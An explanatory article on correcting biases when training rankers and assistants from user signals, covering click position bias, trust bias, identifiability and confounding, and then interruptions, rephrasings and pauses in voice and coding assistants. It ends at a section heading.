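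Search engines can sometimes avoid deliberate swaps. They regularly test new rankers on some users, so old logs often contain the same result for the same query at several ranks. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2019) uses these accidental swaps, a technique called intervention harvesting. The technique can compare neighbouring ranks, compare each rank with a fixed one, or use all pairs of ranks, as Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*.

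Harvesting works only if results moved for reasons unrelated to how much people wanted them. Suppose an engine moves a football club's ticket page to the top on match days. The page gets more clicks there partly because of its position and partly because more people want tickets, but the ratio counts the whole increase as an effect of position. Deliberately swapping results at random avoids this problem because the order each user sees doesn't depend on demand.

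Another approach estimates propensity and relevance together from the clicks. The dual learning algorithm (DLA), for instance, uses its current estimate of each to improve the other. This does not worsen users' experience, but it works only if the effects of propensity and relevance can be told apart in the log.

Most of these methods produce one propensity per position for all users, although some people scroll much further than others. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) lets examination differ from user to user. Its test used simulated users because the public datasets contain no information about real ones.

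### Heavy weights and small numbers

An estimate can be right on average and still be far off in any particular log. For one showing of a result with relevance $r$ and propensity $p$, the variance of the weighted click is

$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{c}{p}\right) = \frac{p r (1 - p r)}{p^2} = \frac{r}{p} - r^2$$

which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. In the example above, B's corrected total of 600 has a standard deviation of about 40. If only 1% of users examined B, the engine could expect 6 clicks in 1,000 showings. Each would count as 100, and the standard deviation would be about 244. A single user clicking by accident would move B past many of its rivals.

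Clipping replaces each propensity $p$ with $\max(\tau, p)$, where $\tau$ is a chosen floor. With a floor of 0.1, B's six clicks count as 10 each. The standard deviation drops to 24, but B's expected total also drops, from 600 to 60. With a floor of 1, every click counts once and the correction disappears. Clipping helped Joachims and colleagues on small logs, where the reduction in variance can outweigh the added bias.

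This compromise is very common. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, is surprised by how much researchers emphasise that their estimators are unbiased while using clipped, biased versions in their experiments. One remedy is to lower the clipping floor as the log grows, so that the bias vanishes in the long run.

Doubly robust estimation fills the gap with a prediction. Suppose a model predicts relevance $\hat r$ from the content of the page, and $\hat p$ is the estimated propensity. If the log recorded whether the user examined the result, the estimate for one showing would be

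$$\hat r + \frac{o}{\hat p}\,(r - \hat r)$$

The doubly robust estimator starts from a predicted relevance $\hat r$ and uses the observed cases to correct the prediction's errors. If $r$ is the true relevance, $p$ the true propensity and $\hat p$ the estimated propensity, the average estimate is $\hat r + \frac{p}{\hat p}(r - \hat r)$. This equals $r$ if either the propensity or the prediction is right, which is why statisticians call the estimator doubly robust. In the earlier example, IPS used the wrong propensity of 0.6 for B and estimated its relevance at 0.3. With the same propensity and a prediction of 0.5, the doubly robust estimate is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$, which is close to the true 0.6 and high enough to put B back above A.

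Click logs, however, don't record examination. An unclicked result may be one that the user rejected or one they never saw. Putting the probability $\hat p$ in place of the unknown $o$ gives $\hat r + (c - \hat p\, \hat r)/\hat p$, which simplifies to $c/\hat p$. The prediction cancels and plain IPS is left. It becomes useful again with clipping. When the floor exceeds the propensity, the estimate is

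$$\hat r + \frac{c - \hat p\,\hat r}{\tau} = \frac{c}{\tau} + \left(1 - \frac{\hat p}{\tau}\right)\hat r$$

If 1% of users examine B, the floor is 0.1 and the prediction is 0.5, the expected total is 510 instead of 60, and the standard deviation is still 24. Most of that total now comes from the prediction, so the estimate's accuracy depends mostly on the model that makes it. The double guarantee is also gone, since a wrong propensity now makes the estimate wrong even when the prediction is perfect.

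### Why weights cannot undo trust

Mistaken clicks were harmless in the simulation because they were equally common at every rank, but trust bias makes them more common near the top. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke showed in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) that no choice of weights can correct for this bias.

In their model, a user examines rank $k$ with probability $\theta_k$, then clicks a relevant result with probability $\epsilon_k^+$ and an irrelevant one with probability $\epsilon_k^-$. If $r$ is now the probability that the result is relevant,

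$$P(\text{click}) = \theta_k\big(\epsilon_k^+ r + \epsilon_k^-(1 - r)\big) = \alpha_k r + \beta_k$$

with slope $\alpha_k = \theta_k(\epsilon_k^+ - \epsilon_k^-)$ and offset $\beta_k = \theta_k \epsilon_k^-$. The offset is the click rate of a completely irrelevant result.

Suppose a result with relevance $r$ has a click rate of $0.6r + 0.3$ in first place and $0.3r + 0.03$ in fifth. At a relevance of 0.5, the rates are 60% and 18%, so a click in fifth place would have to count 3.3 times as much as one in first. At a relevance of 0.1, the rates are 36% and 6%, and it would have to count 6 times as much. The right weight therefore depends on the relevance, which is the quantity being estimated. Vardasbi and colleagues prove that this happens whenever trust bias is present, except in the unlikely case that trust multiplies correct and mistaken clicks by the same factor.

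The proof also covers the correction for trust bias by Agarwal and colleagues, which only shrinks the weight of each click. The solution is to subtract the offset before dividing by the slope:

$$\hat r = \frac{c - \beta_k}{\alpha_k}$$

This is called an affine correction, because an affine function is a straight line that need not pass through zero. A result now loses $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$ points each time it appears in first place and gains $1/0.6 \approx 1.67$ points for each click. A worthless result shown there 1,000 times gets 300 mistaken clicks, which add 500 points, and loses 500 for being shown, so its total is zero. Without trust bias, the correction orders rankings the same way IPS does.

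Vardasbi and colleagues tested the affine correction on two collections of expert-rated search results, with up to 8 million simulated clicks. Beyond a million clicks, it beat both IPS and the method of Agarwal and colleagues in every setting. With mild position bias, it came close to a ranker trained on the true relevance. With severe position bias, it was still improving at the largest log size, and on small logs it did no better than the other methods, or slightly worse. Estimating $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ from the same clicks reduced performance only slightly. Because the simulated users followed the slope-and-offset model, the test doesn't measure how well that model fits real users' trust.

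Oosterhuis showed that a straight line is also the limit of what such corrections can handle. Nearly all of them assign one value, $f_1$, to a click and another, $f_0$, to the absence of a click, and then average over the log. For a result that always appears in the same place, the average is

$$P(\text{click})\, f_1 + \big(1 - P(\text{click})\big) f_0 = f_0 + P(\text{click})\,(f_1 - f_0)$$

This is a straight-line function of the click probability, so it can equal the relevance at every level only if the click probability is a straight-line function of relevance.

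The cascade model meets this condition, because the chance that a user reaches a result depends only on the results above it. The condition fails when people compare all the results before choosing one. In a standard model of such choices, the probability of clicking a result is its relevance divided by the total relevance of everything on the list. If the other results add up to 0.5, a result with a relevance of 0.5 gets 50% of the clicks and one with a relevance of 1 gets 67%. The relationship between clicks and relevance is therefore not linear, and no correction of this type can make it linear unless we already know the relevance of the results. Oosterhuis suggests that the field stop promising "unbiased" learning and speak of "debiased" or "click-based" learning instead.

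### When quality and position cannot be separated

Click models avoid this limit by fitting relevance and propensity together, but they have a different weakness. Oosterhuis illustrates this with four results and two rankings, where every click probability is known exactly and everyone is known to examine the first position.

| Position | First ranking | Click rate | Second ranking | Click rate |
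|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.90 | B | 0.80 |
| 2 | B | 0.64 | A | 0.72 |
| 3 | C | 0.40 | D | 0.20 |
| 4 | D | 0.05 | C | 0.10 |

From the log, we can work out that A has a relevance of 0.9 and B of 0.8, and that people examine second place 80% of the time. For the lower two places, we can work out only that C is twice as relevant as D and that people examine third place four times as often as fourth. C might have a relevance of 1, with third place examined 40% of the time, or a relevance of 0.5, with third place examined 80% of the time. C belongs at the top of the list in the first case and below both A and B in the second. Both cases fit the log perfectly, so relevance is not identifiable.

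Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this into a general test in *Identifiability Matters*. The test uses a graph with a point for each position and a line between two positions if the same result has appeared in both. The clicks determine the relative relevance of all the results if and only if every point can be reached from every other. In the example, a line connects positions 1 and 2 and another connects positions 3 and 4, but no line connects the two pairs. Showing C in second place even occasionally would connect them.

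Chen and colleagues simulated a log with two such islands and trained three standard correction methods on it. All three predicted the clicks almost perfectly, but they scored between 0.79 and 0.88 on a measure of the top result's quality, where 1 is ideal. Ignoring position bias gave a score of 0.71. After one well-chosen swap to join the islands, all three methods scored 1.00 or just below. A log with $K$ islands needs $K - 1$ such swaps, far fewer than random swapping across all queries would require.

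The problem gets worse as researchers account for more kinds of bias, because each combination of, say, position and result type is a separate point in the graph. In TianGong-ST, a real search log, positions and result types together produced 20,704 points in 2,900 disconnected groups. In two other collections, the graph was connected when only position was considered, but it split apart when 20 made-up types of context were added to one and 200 to the other.

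Where swaps are impossible, Chen and colleagues join islands by assuming that two similar positions have the same propensity. This brings back some error if the propensities differ. In their larger simulations, joining islands improved the rankings only slightly, from 0.741 to 0.745 on one collection and from 0.682 to 0.684 on the other, on a scale where 1 is ideal.

Similar pages can sometimes stand in for identical ones. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, studied two-tower models, which are popular in industry. One network scores the result from its features, a second scores the position, and the sum gives the click probability:

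$$P(\text{click}) = \sigma(\gamma_d + \theta_k)$$

Here $\gamma_d$ is the score of result $d$, $\theta_k$ is the score of position $k$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The engine ranks new results with the first network alone. If some results only appear in fifth place, adding 1 to each of their scores and subtracting 1 from $\theta_5$ changes no prediction. But if very similar pages also appear in fourth place, and the network gives similar pages similar scores, it can't raise one group's scores without raising the other's. Describing each page with more features leaves fewer pages that resemble each other, which can make it harder to separate quality from position.

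### When the old ranking used hidden information

Several researchers had noticed that two-tower models learn worse rankings when the clicks come from a better search engine. One explanation was confounding: a good engine puts relevant results at the top, so position and relevance are correlated, and the model mixes up their effects.

Hager and colleagues showed that this correlation does no harm by itself. If the model can describe users' clicks exactly and its parameters are identifiable, the old ranking has no effect on what it learns. The old ranking biases the model when the model makes errors that correlate with where the old engine placed the results.

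Suppose the old engine ranked news stories partly by how recent they were, but the new model isn't given their dates. Fresh stories appear at the top and get many clicks. Without the dates, the new model attributes those clicks to position rather than freshness, so it overestimates position bias and discounts clicks at the top too heavily.

The team simulated this by giving the old ranker all 136 features in a collection from the Bing search engine and the new model only 100. They also fitted a linear model to users whose preferences were not linear. In both cases the estimates of position bias were wrong even when the results appeared in random order, and they got worse as the old ranking became more fixed. Some of the earlier evidence for confounding had the same cause. Those studies had simulated a good search engine by sorting pages by expert ratings. The features can't fully predict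 these ratings, so the simulated engine used information that the new model lacked.

The best remedy is to give the new model the missing information. If nobody recorded the old engine's rules, Hager and colleagues suggest weighting each record by one over the probability that the engine put that result in that position. This imitates a log in which every result appeared equally often in every position. The weighting reduced the distortion when the old ranking included some randomness, but had no effect when the order never changed. In both cases, the model's own errors remained.

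### The test on Baidu's logs

Most of this evidence comes from simulated clicks. In 2022, Zou and colleagues released a real log from the Chinese search engine Baidu, with more than 1.2 billion searches and a separate set of expert relevance ratings. In their tests, four well-known corrections did no better overall than ignoring position bias. But those tests had problems, since a random ordering of the pages scored higher than any of the trained models.

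Hager and colleagues repeated the comparison more carefully in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*. They removed placeholder entries, which made up about a fifth of the log, estimated position bias from the log itself and tuned each method. They trained on about 1.8 million searches and tested on 6,985 queries with expert ratings. The table shows DCG@10, the total credit for relevant results in the top ten, with less credit for those further down. Each row uses a different training loss, the formula that turns clicks into errors to reduce. The first two columns of scores are for a small network that learns from fixed descriptions of the pages, and the last two are for a full language model that learns from the clicks.

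| What the loss considers | Small network, uncorrected | Small network, corrected | Language model, uncorrected | Language model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One result at a time | 7.55 | 7.44 (IPS), 7.64 (two-tower) | 7.25 | 6.30 (IPS), 7.46 (two-tower) |
| The whole list | 7.84 | 7.89 (IPS), 7.89 (DLA) | 8.48 | 7.45 (IPS), 7.80 (DLA) |
| Pairs of results | 8.23 | 8.22 (pairwise debiasing) | – | – |

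Choosing a better loss helped far more than correcting for position, and some corrections seriously harmed the language model. The failure of pairwise debiasing is the least surprising. The method assumes that, at each position, the probability of a click is a fixed multiple of the probability that the result is relevant, and the probability of no click is a fixed multiple of the probability that it is irrelevant. Oosterhuis had shown that when results differ in relevance, both assumptions can hold only if the multiples are 1, in which case there is no bias to correct.

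BM25, a decades-old formula that scores a page by how well its words match the query, reached 9.54 without learning from clicks. It beat every model in the study, including some that received the BM25 score as an input. Training on clicks had made those models worse at using that score.

Four estimates showed strong position bias, and the corrected models that predict clicks did so better than the uncorrected one, so a lack of position bias can't explain the result. Yet these corrected models were no better at predicting the experts' ratings. Hager and colleagues also consider an identifiability problem unlikely, because the four estimates agreed. But they suspect that results in this log changed position because of hidden context rather than at random, which could bias all four estimates in the same way.

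A mismatch between training and testing is a more convincing explanation. The models learned from clicks on the top ten results, nearly all of which probably matched the query's words already. The experts also rated pages from among the top 1,000 candidates, many of them presumably much less relevant, and simple word matching can be quite effective there. Only 13% of the test queries appeared in the training data. Users and experts may also want different things, since a user clicks to meet a need that a rater can only guess at. The live test by Joachims and colleagues used clicks both to train the model and to measure success, so it could not have revealed this disagreement. Both results can be true, because correcting for position may give users more of what they click on without improving the experts' ratings.

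Later papers have tried to get better results from the same Baidu log. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) trains on its clicks with propensities estimated for each query. *RewardRank* (2025) learns from whether a list received any click, and reports a DCG@10 of 8.42, compared with 8.23 for the best small network in the earlier study. Its score is still well below BM25's, and slightly below the 8.48 that Hager and colleagues got from a language model with no correction for position.

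## What does an interruption say about the answer it cuts off?

Click logs are rarely wrong about whether someone clicked, though the reason for the click can be misread. Interruptions are harder to record accurately, because a voice assistant has to judge from sound whether the user interrupted at all. Before developers count an apparent interruption against an answer, they need to know whether the user meant to take the turn, why they wanted it, and whether the answer was at fault. A mistake about any of these puts a wrong label into the training data.

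### Barge-ins that never happened

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Duplex Conversation*, describe how Alibaba's telephone customer service ran into this problem. Under a simple rule, the assistant took it as an interruption whenever its speech recogniser picked up words with enough confidence. When the team went through past traffic, only 11% of these triggers were real attempts to interrupt. The other 89% were false alarms:

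- backchannels and greetings from callers who did not want the turn;
- noise, including other voices in the background;
- echoes, in which the assistant heard itself;
- mistimed turns, in which the assistant started before the caller's last word and then took that word for an interruption.

When the assistant mistimes its turn, its mistake is talking over the caller, who may have had no objection to the answer.

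Suppose a training process labels every trigger as a complaint. Out of 1,000 triggers, 110 are real barge-ins. The study didn't measure how many of those callers disliked the answer, so assume that half did. Then 55 of the labels are right and the other 945 are wrong.

A better detector helps, though less than its test scores suggest. Lin and colleagues trained one on both the sound and the transcript. In testing, 91% of the clips it classed as barge-ins were real, and it found 86% of the real ones. The 91% figure depends on how common real barge-ins are in the test. If they made up half of the clips (another assumption), the detector wrongly accepted about 8% of the false ones. At the same rates, it would accept 95 real barge-ins and 73 false ones from the 1,000 triggers.

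| | Every trigger | Trained detector | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events counted as barge-ins | 1,000 | 168 | 110 |
| Real barge-ins among them | 110 | 95 | 110 |
| Complaints, if half of real barge-ins are complaints | 55 | 47 | 55 |
| Share of labels that are right | 5.5% | 28% | 50% |

The last column is an upper limit, because even a detector that never mistakes a cough for an interruption can't separate complaints from other reasons for interrupting.

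Sometimes the assistant hears the user correctly but the words are meant for someone else, as with the parent talking to a child in the kitchen. In *Device Directedness with Contextual Cues for Spoken Dialog Systems*, Bekal, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) had people interrupt a chatbot in homes, cars, malls and streets. Half of the interruptions were replies to the chatbot and half were unrelated remarks, such as asking for a coffee. The team scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of replies found. Plain voice detection scored 65.4, slightly below the 66.7 that would come from treating every interruption as a reply. The best model, which also took account of what the chatbot had just asked, scored 81.3. The speakers were acting and had a list of suggested remarks to choose from, so results on real asides could differ.

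Voice models can also mistake someone else's interruption for the user's own words. In an example from *Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an assistant, "Should we order the new pasta?" and a companion cuts in with "No, let's just get the usual." Current voice models often treat both sentences as the user's, as if the user had changed their mind. A model that learned from that exchange would attribute the companion's preference to the user. Training on examples of such interruptions helped, but models tended to rely on the wording and ignore the change of voice, so the team added recordings in which one person speaks both parts.

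Detectors had improved a good deal by 2026. In *Semantic-Aware Interruption Detection in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Xia, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested five systems on 3,200 clips of real conversations between people and 500 clips of noise or near-silence. The table shows how often each system reacted when it shouldn't have, and how long it took to react to real interruptions.

| System | False interruptions, share of all clips | Average delay |
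|---|---|---|
| Plain voice detection | 84.0% | 0 s |
| Freeze-Omni | 53.2% | 0.17 s |
| FireRedChat | 47.6% | 1.05 s |
| Moshi (English and noise clips only) | 11.8% | 2.52 s |
| The team's own detector | 12.4% | 0.39 s |

Moshi, a full-duplex model, stopped wrongly in only 1% of the English conversations, but it also stopped in 168 of the 300 near-silent clips. Its delay in stopping affects training as well as the user's patience. If a log records only when the assistant fell silent, a delay of 2.5 seconds places the interruption about six words too late at an ordinary speaking rate, which can be enough to attribute it to the wrong sentence.

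The team's own detector feeds the audio into a small language model and reacts only after three "interrupt" decisions in a row. The test favored this detector because the team used the same method to label its training data and the test clips. Real interruptions made up 59% of the clips, far more than in Alibaba's customer service, so a larger share of the detector's alarms would probably be false there.

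False alarms can produce further misleading signals. When a user murmurs "mm-hm" and the assistant stops, it should resume exactly where it left off. In *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a test of how voice models recover from interruptions, OpenAI's audio models did this in 7% to 31% of cases, Google's Gemini 2.5 models in 62% to 68%, and the newer Gemini 3 models in only 13% to 32%. Failures include starting over and jumping to another part of the task. A user who complains at that point is reacting to the bad restart, but the complaint could easily be logged as a reaction to the original answer.

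### Why people cut in

Researchers who study human conversation divide interruptions into cooperative ones, which support the speaker, and disruptive or intrusive ones, which take control of the conversation. *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots* (Cao, Moon and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. Cooperative interrupters express agreement, supply a word the speaker is looking for, or ask for clarification. Disruptive interrupters disagree, develop the topic themselves, change the subject, or sum up the speaker's point to avoid hearing the rest.

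Whether an interruption is cooperative or disruptive doesn't show whether the listener is satisfied. A passenger who interrupts directions to ask "wait, which exit?" is being cooperative but has found the directions unclear. A colleague who interrupts with their own idea is being disruptive, perhaps because they liked what they heard. Of the disruptive motives, only disagreement is clearly an objection to the content.

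Cao and colleagues then built a robot designed to recognise why someone is interrupting, and 21 people talked with it for about 207 minutes in total. Two of the researchers coded the 121 interruptions by hand.

| Type | Count | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Disruptive | 92 | 58 asked a question, 7 gave an opinion, 27 made some other statement |
| Agreement | 18 | 13 gave a backchannel, 5 made a longer remark |
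| Clarification | 9 | All asked about something the robot had said |
| Assistance | 2 | Both offered an idea |

Most of the disruptive interruptions were questions, such as what the robot thought of adding a pistol to a list of survival gear. People who ask for the robot's opinion are unlikely to have dismissed it. Some of the 34 statements were objections. One participant rejected the robot's cosmetic mirror and wanted a pistol instead, and another said they didn't have time.

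The researchers set out to provoke interruptions, so the counts don't show how often people would interrupt an ordinary assistant. In one task, participants had five minutes on a countdown clock to choose equipment for surviving in a desert. In the other, they prepared a talk on capital punishment while the robot argued the opposite side. Twice in each task the robot talked for about a minute, once with disclaimers and once with an unrelated story or facts. Participants interrupted in 86 of 312 exchanges (28%) in the desert task and 35 of 213 (16%) in the capital punishment task. The difference may be due more to the clock than to the quality of the answers.

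The robot's voice may have mattered too. Earlier research had found that people interrupt women more often than men, particularly women who avoid eye contact. The team therefore gave the robot a woman's name and voice and had it look away while talking. There was no male-voiced robot for comparison, so the study can't show whether these choices led to more interruptions. If they did, two assistants could give identical answers and one could be interrupted more often. That would be a presentation bias, like the extra clicks that bold type attracts.

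Some people wanted to interrupt but didn't. On seven occasions, participants opened their mouths or otherwise moved as if to speak but made no sound. In an audio log, these moments would be indistinguishable from contented listening.

Two recent datasets for voice assistants that carry out tasks classify users' motives for interrupting in more detail. *SpokenUS* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user for testing voice assistants, has three categories: correcting the system, asking for clarification and moving on after hearing enough. *IHBench* has six, including impatience, a change of topic and resistance to a request. The table combines the two lists.

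| Reason | Example | What it suggests about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant made a mistake | "No, it's three," when it books a table for two | Wrong, though the speech recogniser may have caused it |
| The user made a mistake earlier | Taking a hyphen out of an email address | Nothing |
| Confusion | "Which address?" | Unclear, or the address was about to come |
| Having heard enough | "Thank you!" | It worked |
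| Impatience | Asking to skip an explanation | Too long or too slow, but perhaps correct |
| A new topic | Asking about unpaid invoices | Nothing |
| Resistance | Refusing to give out personal details by phone | The request was unwelcome, however well worded |

In *IHBench*, a "correction" is the user fixing something they themselves said in an earlier turn, which is easy to confuse with the user correcting the assistant. A classifier that learned to treat "actually" and "wait" as complaints would penalise the assistant for correctly understanding what the user had said.

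Neither dataset can show how common each motive is. *SpokenUS* picked a quarter of the user turns in existing dialogues as candidates, and a language model inserted barge-ins where they seemed to fit. Human raters found 83% of these barge-ins appropriate. The conversations in *IHBench* are also synthetic. Both teams wanted realistic tests for voice assistants, for which the true frequencies matter less.

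### Interrupting an agent that writes code

Interruptions are easier to identify with coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's behalf, because users stop them by hand. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted the company's own agent, Claude Code, in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

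The agent is unlikely to serve experts worse, even though they interrupt it more. Anthropic points out that experienced users also let the agent work without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Beginners check each action before it happens, so they have less need to stop the agent midway, while experts let it run and step in when something looks wrong. It's also possible that people who like to intervene are more likely to keep using the product. In either case, a reward that counted interruptions as failures would score the same agent lower when experts use it.

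Within a more stable group, interruptions might still reflect the quality of the answers. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3. The staff may also have learned to write better instructions over those months.

Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. These were the most common:

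| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing | 7% |
| They had changed their requirements | 5% |

At least 19% of the interruptions (the last three rows combined) needn't reflect badly on the agent. The largest group is the hardest to interpret because it combines users who corrected a mistake with users who supplied a fact they had left out, and those two cases call for opposite labels. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the sessions to check how Claude had sorted the interruptions.

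*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns but objected in words after 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A turn that nobody interrupts is therefore weak evidence of approval. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, which left many misunderstandings for the user to find.

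The same dataset shows how hard it is to check interruptions against an independent measure of success. A language model rated each session from 0 to 100. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest ratings and found that one of the two most common problems was that the user had ended the session by interrupting before the agent produced anything useful. The model had apparently lowered its ratings because of those interruptions, so using the ratings to test whether interruptions predict failure would be partly circular.

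### Deciding who was at fault

Even a clear objection doesn't prove that the answer was bad. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for misunderstandings in 20,574 coding sessions, using written corrections and complaints as evidence. A language model extracted 29,896 episodes, but kept only 53.9% of them when the team had it check each one against the conversation. In some of the rejected cases, the model had labeled the agent's action a fault although the programmer hadn't complained. In others, it had attributed the problem to the agent without seeing the files that the conversation was about.

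Many of the remaining complaints were fair. In 38% of the episodes the agent had broken an explicit instruction, mostly by simply not following it. In another 27% the agent had misread what the programmer wanted. Blame is harder to assign there, because in 44% of these misreadings the request had left out something important. One programmer asked for pagination and meant separate pages, but the agent built a page that keeps loading as you scroll. The agent could have asked first, but its code was a reasonable reading of the request.

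People find these judgements difficult too. Two researchers who independently labelled the causes of 100 episodes chose the same labels 65% of the time, and the language model matched their final decision 72% of the time. The researchers had written evidence to work from, while a barge-in detector has a few seconds of sound.

### How Alexa turned failed requests into corrections

In 2020, Park and colleagues on Amazon's Alexa team found a way around some of these problems. They wanted to improve the component that interprets requests, for example by recognizing that "play a song by Taylor Swift" calls for music by a particular artist. They looked for recurring failures and evidence of what users had wanted, rather than trying to explain each sign of dissatisfaction.

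1. **Flag the failures.** One existing tool marked requests that seemed to have left the user dissatisfied. Tools of this kind can draw on barge-ins, cancelled or abandoned conversations, phrases such as "I said", and Alexa's own error messages. A second tool marked requests that rephrased an earlier one.
2. **Keep the ones this component could fix.** The team trained a model to predict the dissatisfaction flags from the information available to the component. If a doorbell makes someone cut Alexa off, nothing in the request predicts it, so the case gets a low score. If requests of a certain kind fail again and again, the model learns the pattern. This cut more than a million flagged requests to about 300,000.
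3. **Learn corrections from rephrasings.** The team collected over 8 million pairs in which a request failed and a rephrasing in the same session succeeded. They assumed that the interpretation that worked the second time was also right for the first request. One user asked for the weather at Mission Beach and heard about missions near Long Beach, then asked for the weather in San Diego and got it. The first request had evidently been about the weather as well.
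4. **Relabel and retrain.** A model trained on these pairs picked the most promising alternative from the component's own list of candidates. It could do this even for failures that nobody had rephrased. About 3% of the final training data carried such new labels, and the rest taught the system to leave its choices unchanged.

Human annotators checked each stage. Of the requests first flagged as failures, only 14.3% were the component's fault. Another 29.8% were speech recognition errors, and in 24.8% Alexa had interpreted the request correctly but responded badly. The annotators couldn't determine the cause of the remaining 31.1%. Training the component on all of these requests would mostly have penalised it for errors made elsewhere. After the second step, the component was at fault in 39.0% of cases. The other 61.0% had another cause or one the annotators couldn't identify, but the new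 labels were fairly good. In a sample of 1,000, they were better than the old interpretation 399 times and worse 77 times.

In the final test, the old and new systems processed the same live requests, and users saw only the old system's responses. The two systems gave the same interpretation for more than 99% of requests. Annotators compared the interpretations for 2,000 of the requests where the systems differed. They judged the new system's better in 367, worse in 196 and about as good in 1,412, with 25 undecided, so it was better in 65% of the cases where they preferred one. The gains were concentrated in a few areas, such as general knowledge, where the new system was better in 77 cases and worse in 25. In shopping, it was better in only 9 and worse in 7.

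In a separate live experiment, the share of requests flagged as failures fell from 72.9% to 42.2% where the two systems differed. The annotators' comparison, which shows a modest improvement, is better evidence than this large drop, because the flags came from the same kind of tool that had supplied the training data. A system trained to avoid that tool's flags should receive fewer of them, whether or not users are happier. Neither result isolates the effect of interruptions, which were only one of several possible signs of dissatisfaction.

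### What a rephrasing adds

The Alexa method relies on the user's second request because an interruption alone has too many possible explanations. Suppose again that half of 100 real barge-ins are complaints. Suppose also that 60% of the dissatisfied users rephrase their request, and that 10% of the others say something that looks like a rephrasing. That gives 30 rephrasings from dissatisfied users and 5 from the rest, so 86% of the interruptions followed by a rephrasing are complaints, compared with 50% of all interruptions. These percentages are invented, but the share of complaints rises whenever dissatisfied users are more likely than others to rephrase.

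A rephrasing can also complete a preference pair. An interruption alone supplies at most the rejected answer, because it doesn't show what the assistant should have said instead. If the user who asked about eggs says "no, how long for a duck egg?" and listens to the reply, the log contains two answers to what may be the same need, and some evidence that the second met it.

However, the second answer may have been easier to get right. Alexa's component chose from a short list of interpretations, so it made sense to apply the successful one to the first request. A chatbot's answers are open-ended, and a rephrased question often contains information that the first one lacked. If the user didn't mention a duck at first, it was sensible to answer about hen's eggs. Training the model to prefer the duck-egg answer as a reply to the original question would reward it for guessing.

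## Can a pause be read as approval, doubt or trouble?

Unlike a rephrased request, a pause gives a training process no words to work with, only a length and a place in the conversation. Developers of voice assistants still have a reason to study pauses because, as Hashemi, Williams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Measuring User Satisfaction on Smart Speaker Intelligent Assistants*, smart speakers produce no clicks or scrolling from which to judge satisfaction, so timing is one of the few signals left.

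In their review of conversation research, Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, call a silence a pause if the same speaker continues, a gap if someone else takes over and a lapse if nobody does. For the user who asked about eggs, the three might look like this:

| Silence | Example | Possible meaning for the last answer | Other causes |
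|---|---|---|---|
| Pause inside the user's turn | "And what about a… duck egg?" | It was confusing | Searching for a word, stuttering, looking in the fridge |
| Gap before the user replies | The assistant offers to set a timer, and the user takes a second to say yes | Doubt about the offer, or trouble hearing it | Thinking, or checking that the assistant has finished |
| Lapse after the answer | The user says nothing more | It was all they needed | They gave up or left the room |

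Most of the research concerns the gap.

### How long people usually wait

In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009), Stivers, Enfield and colleagues timed answers to yes-or-no questions in video recordings of everyday conversation in ten languages. The average gap was 208 milliseconds (ms), about a fifth of a second, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Japanese speakers were the fastest, at 7 ms, and Danish speakers the slowest, at 469 ms. The review *Human turn-taking development* reports that a later study of 24 languages found an average of only 59 ms.

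Some communities wait longer before answering. *Expanded transition spaces*, a study of the Australian language Garrwa, cites an average gap of 750 ms across 62 pairs of questions and answers. The methods differed, so the comparison with the ten languages is rough. Even so, a system that treated every gap above half a second as doubt would label the typical Garrwa answer, and many ordinary Danish ones, as doubtful.

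### What listeners hear in a delay

Roberts, Francis and Morgan (2006), in *The interaction of inter-turn silence with prosodic cues in listener perceptions*, played people simulated phone calls between friends. One friend made a request or gave an opinion, and the other answered "sure" or "yeah" after 0, 600 or 1,200 ms. The longer the silence, the less the second friend seemed to listeners to be willing to help or to agree, although the answer was always positive. The silence and the length of the word "sure" or "yeah" affected listeners' judgments more than the word's pitch did.

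Roberts, Margutti and Takano repeated the test with speakers of American English, Italian and Japanese in *Judgments Concerning the Valence of Inter-Turn Silence* (2011). Longer silences lowered the ratings in all three languages. The average ratings also differed between the groups, which the researchers take as a sign that the groups expect different amounts of agreement. A model that learned from silences would therefore need a separate baseline for each language.

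Brain recordings also suggest that listeners adjust their expectations as they wait. In *The significance of silence*, the brain response associated with unexpected words was stronger for a "no" than for a "yes" after a 300 ms pause. After a one-second pause, the difference disappeared.

These experiments measure what listeners infer from a pause, which may not be what the person who paused was feeling. In the phone calls, the silence couldn't have reflected reluctance, because the researchers had set its length on a computer.

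### How often a late reply is a refusal

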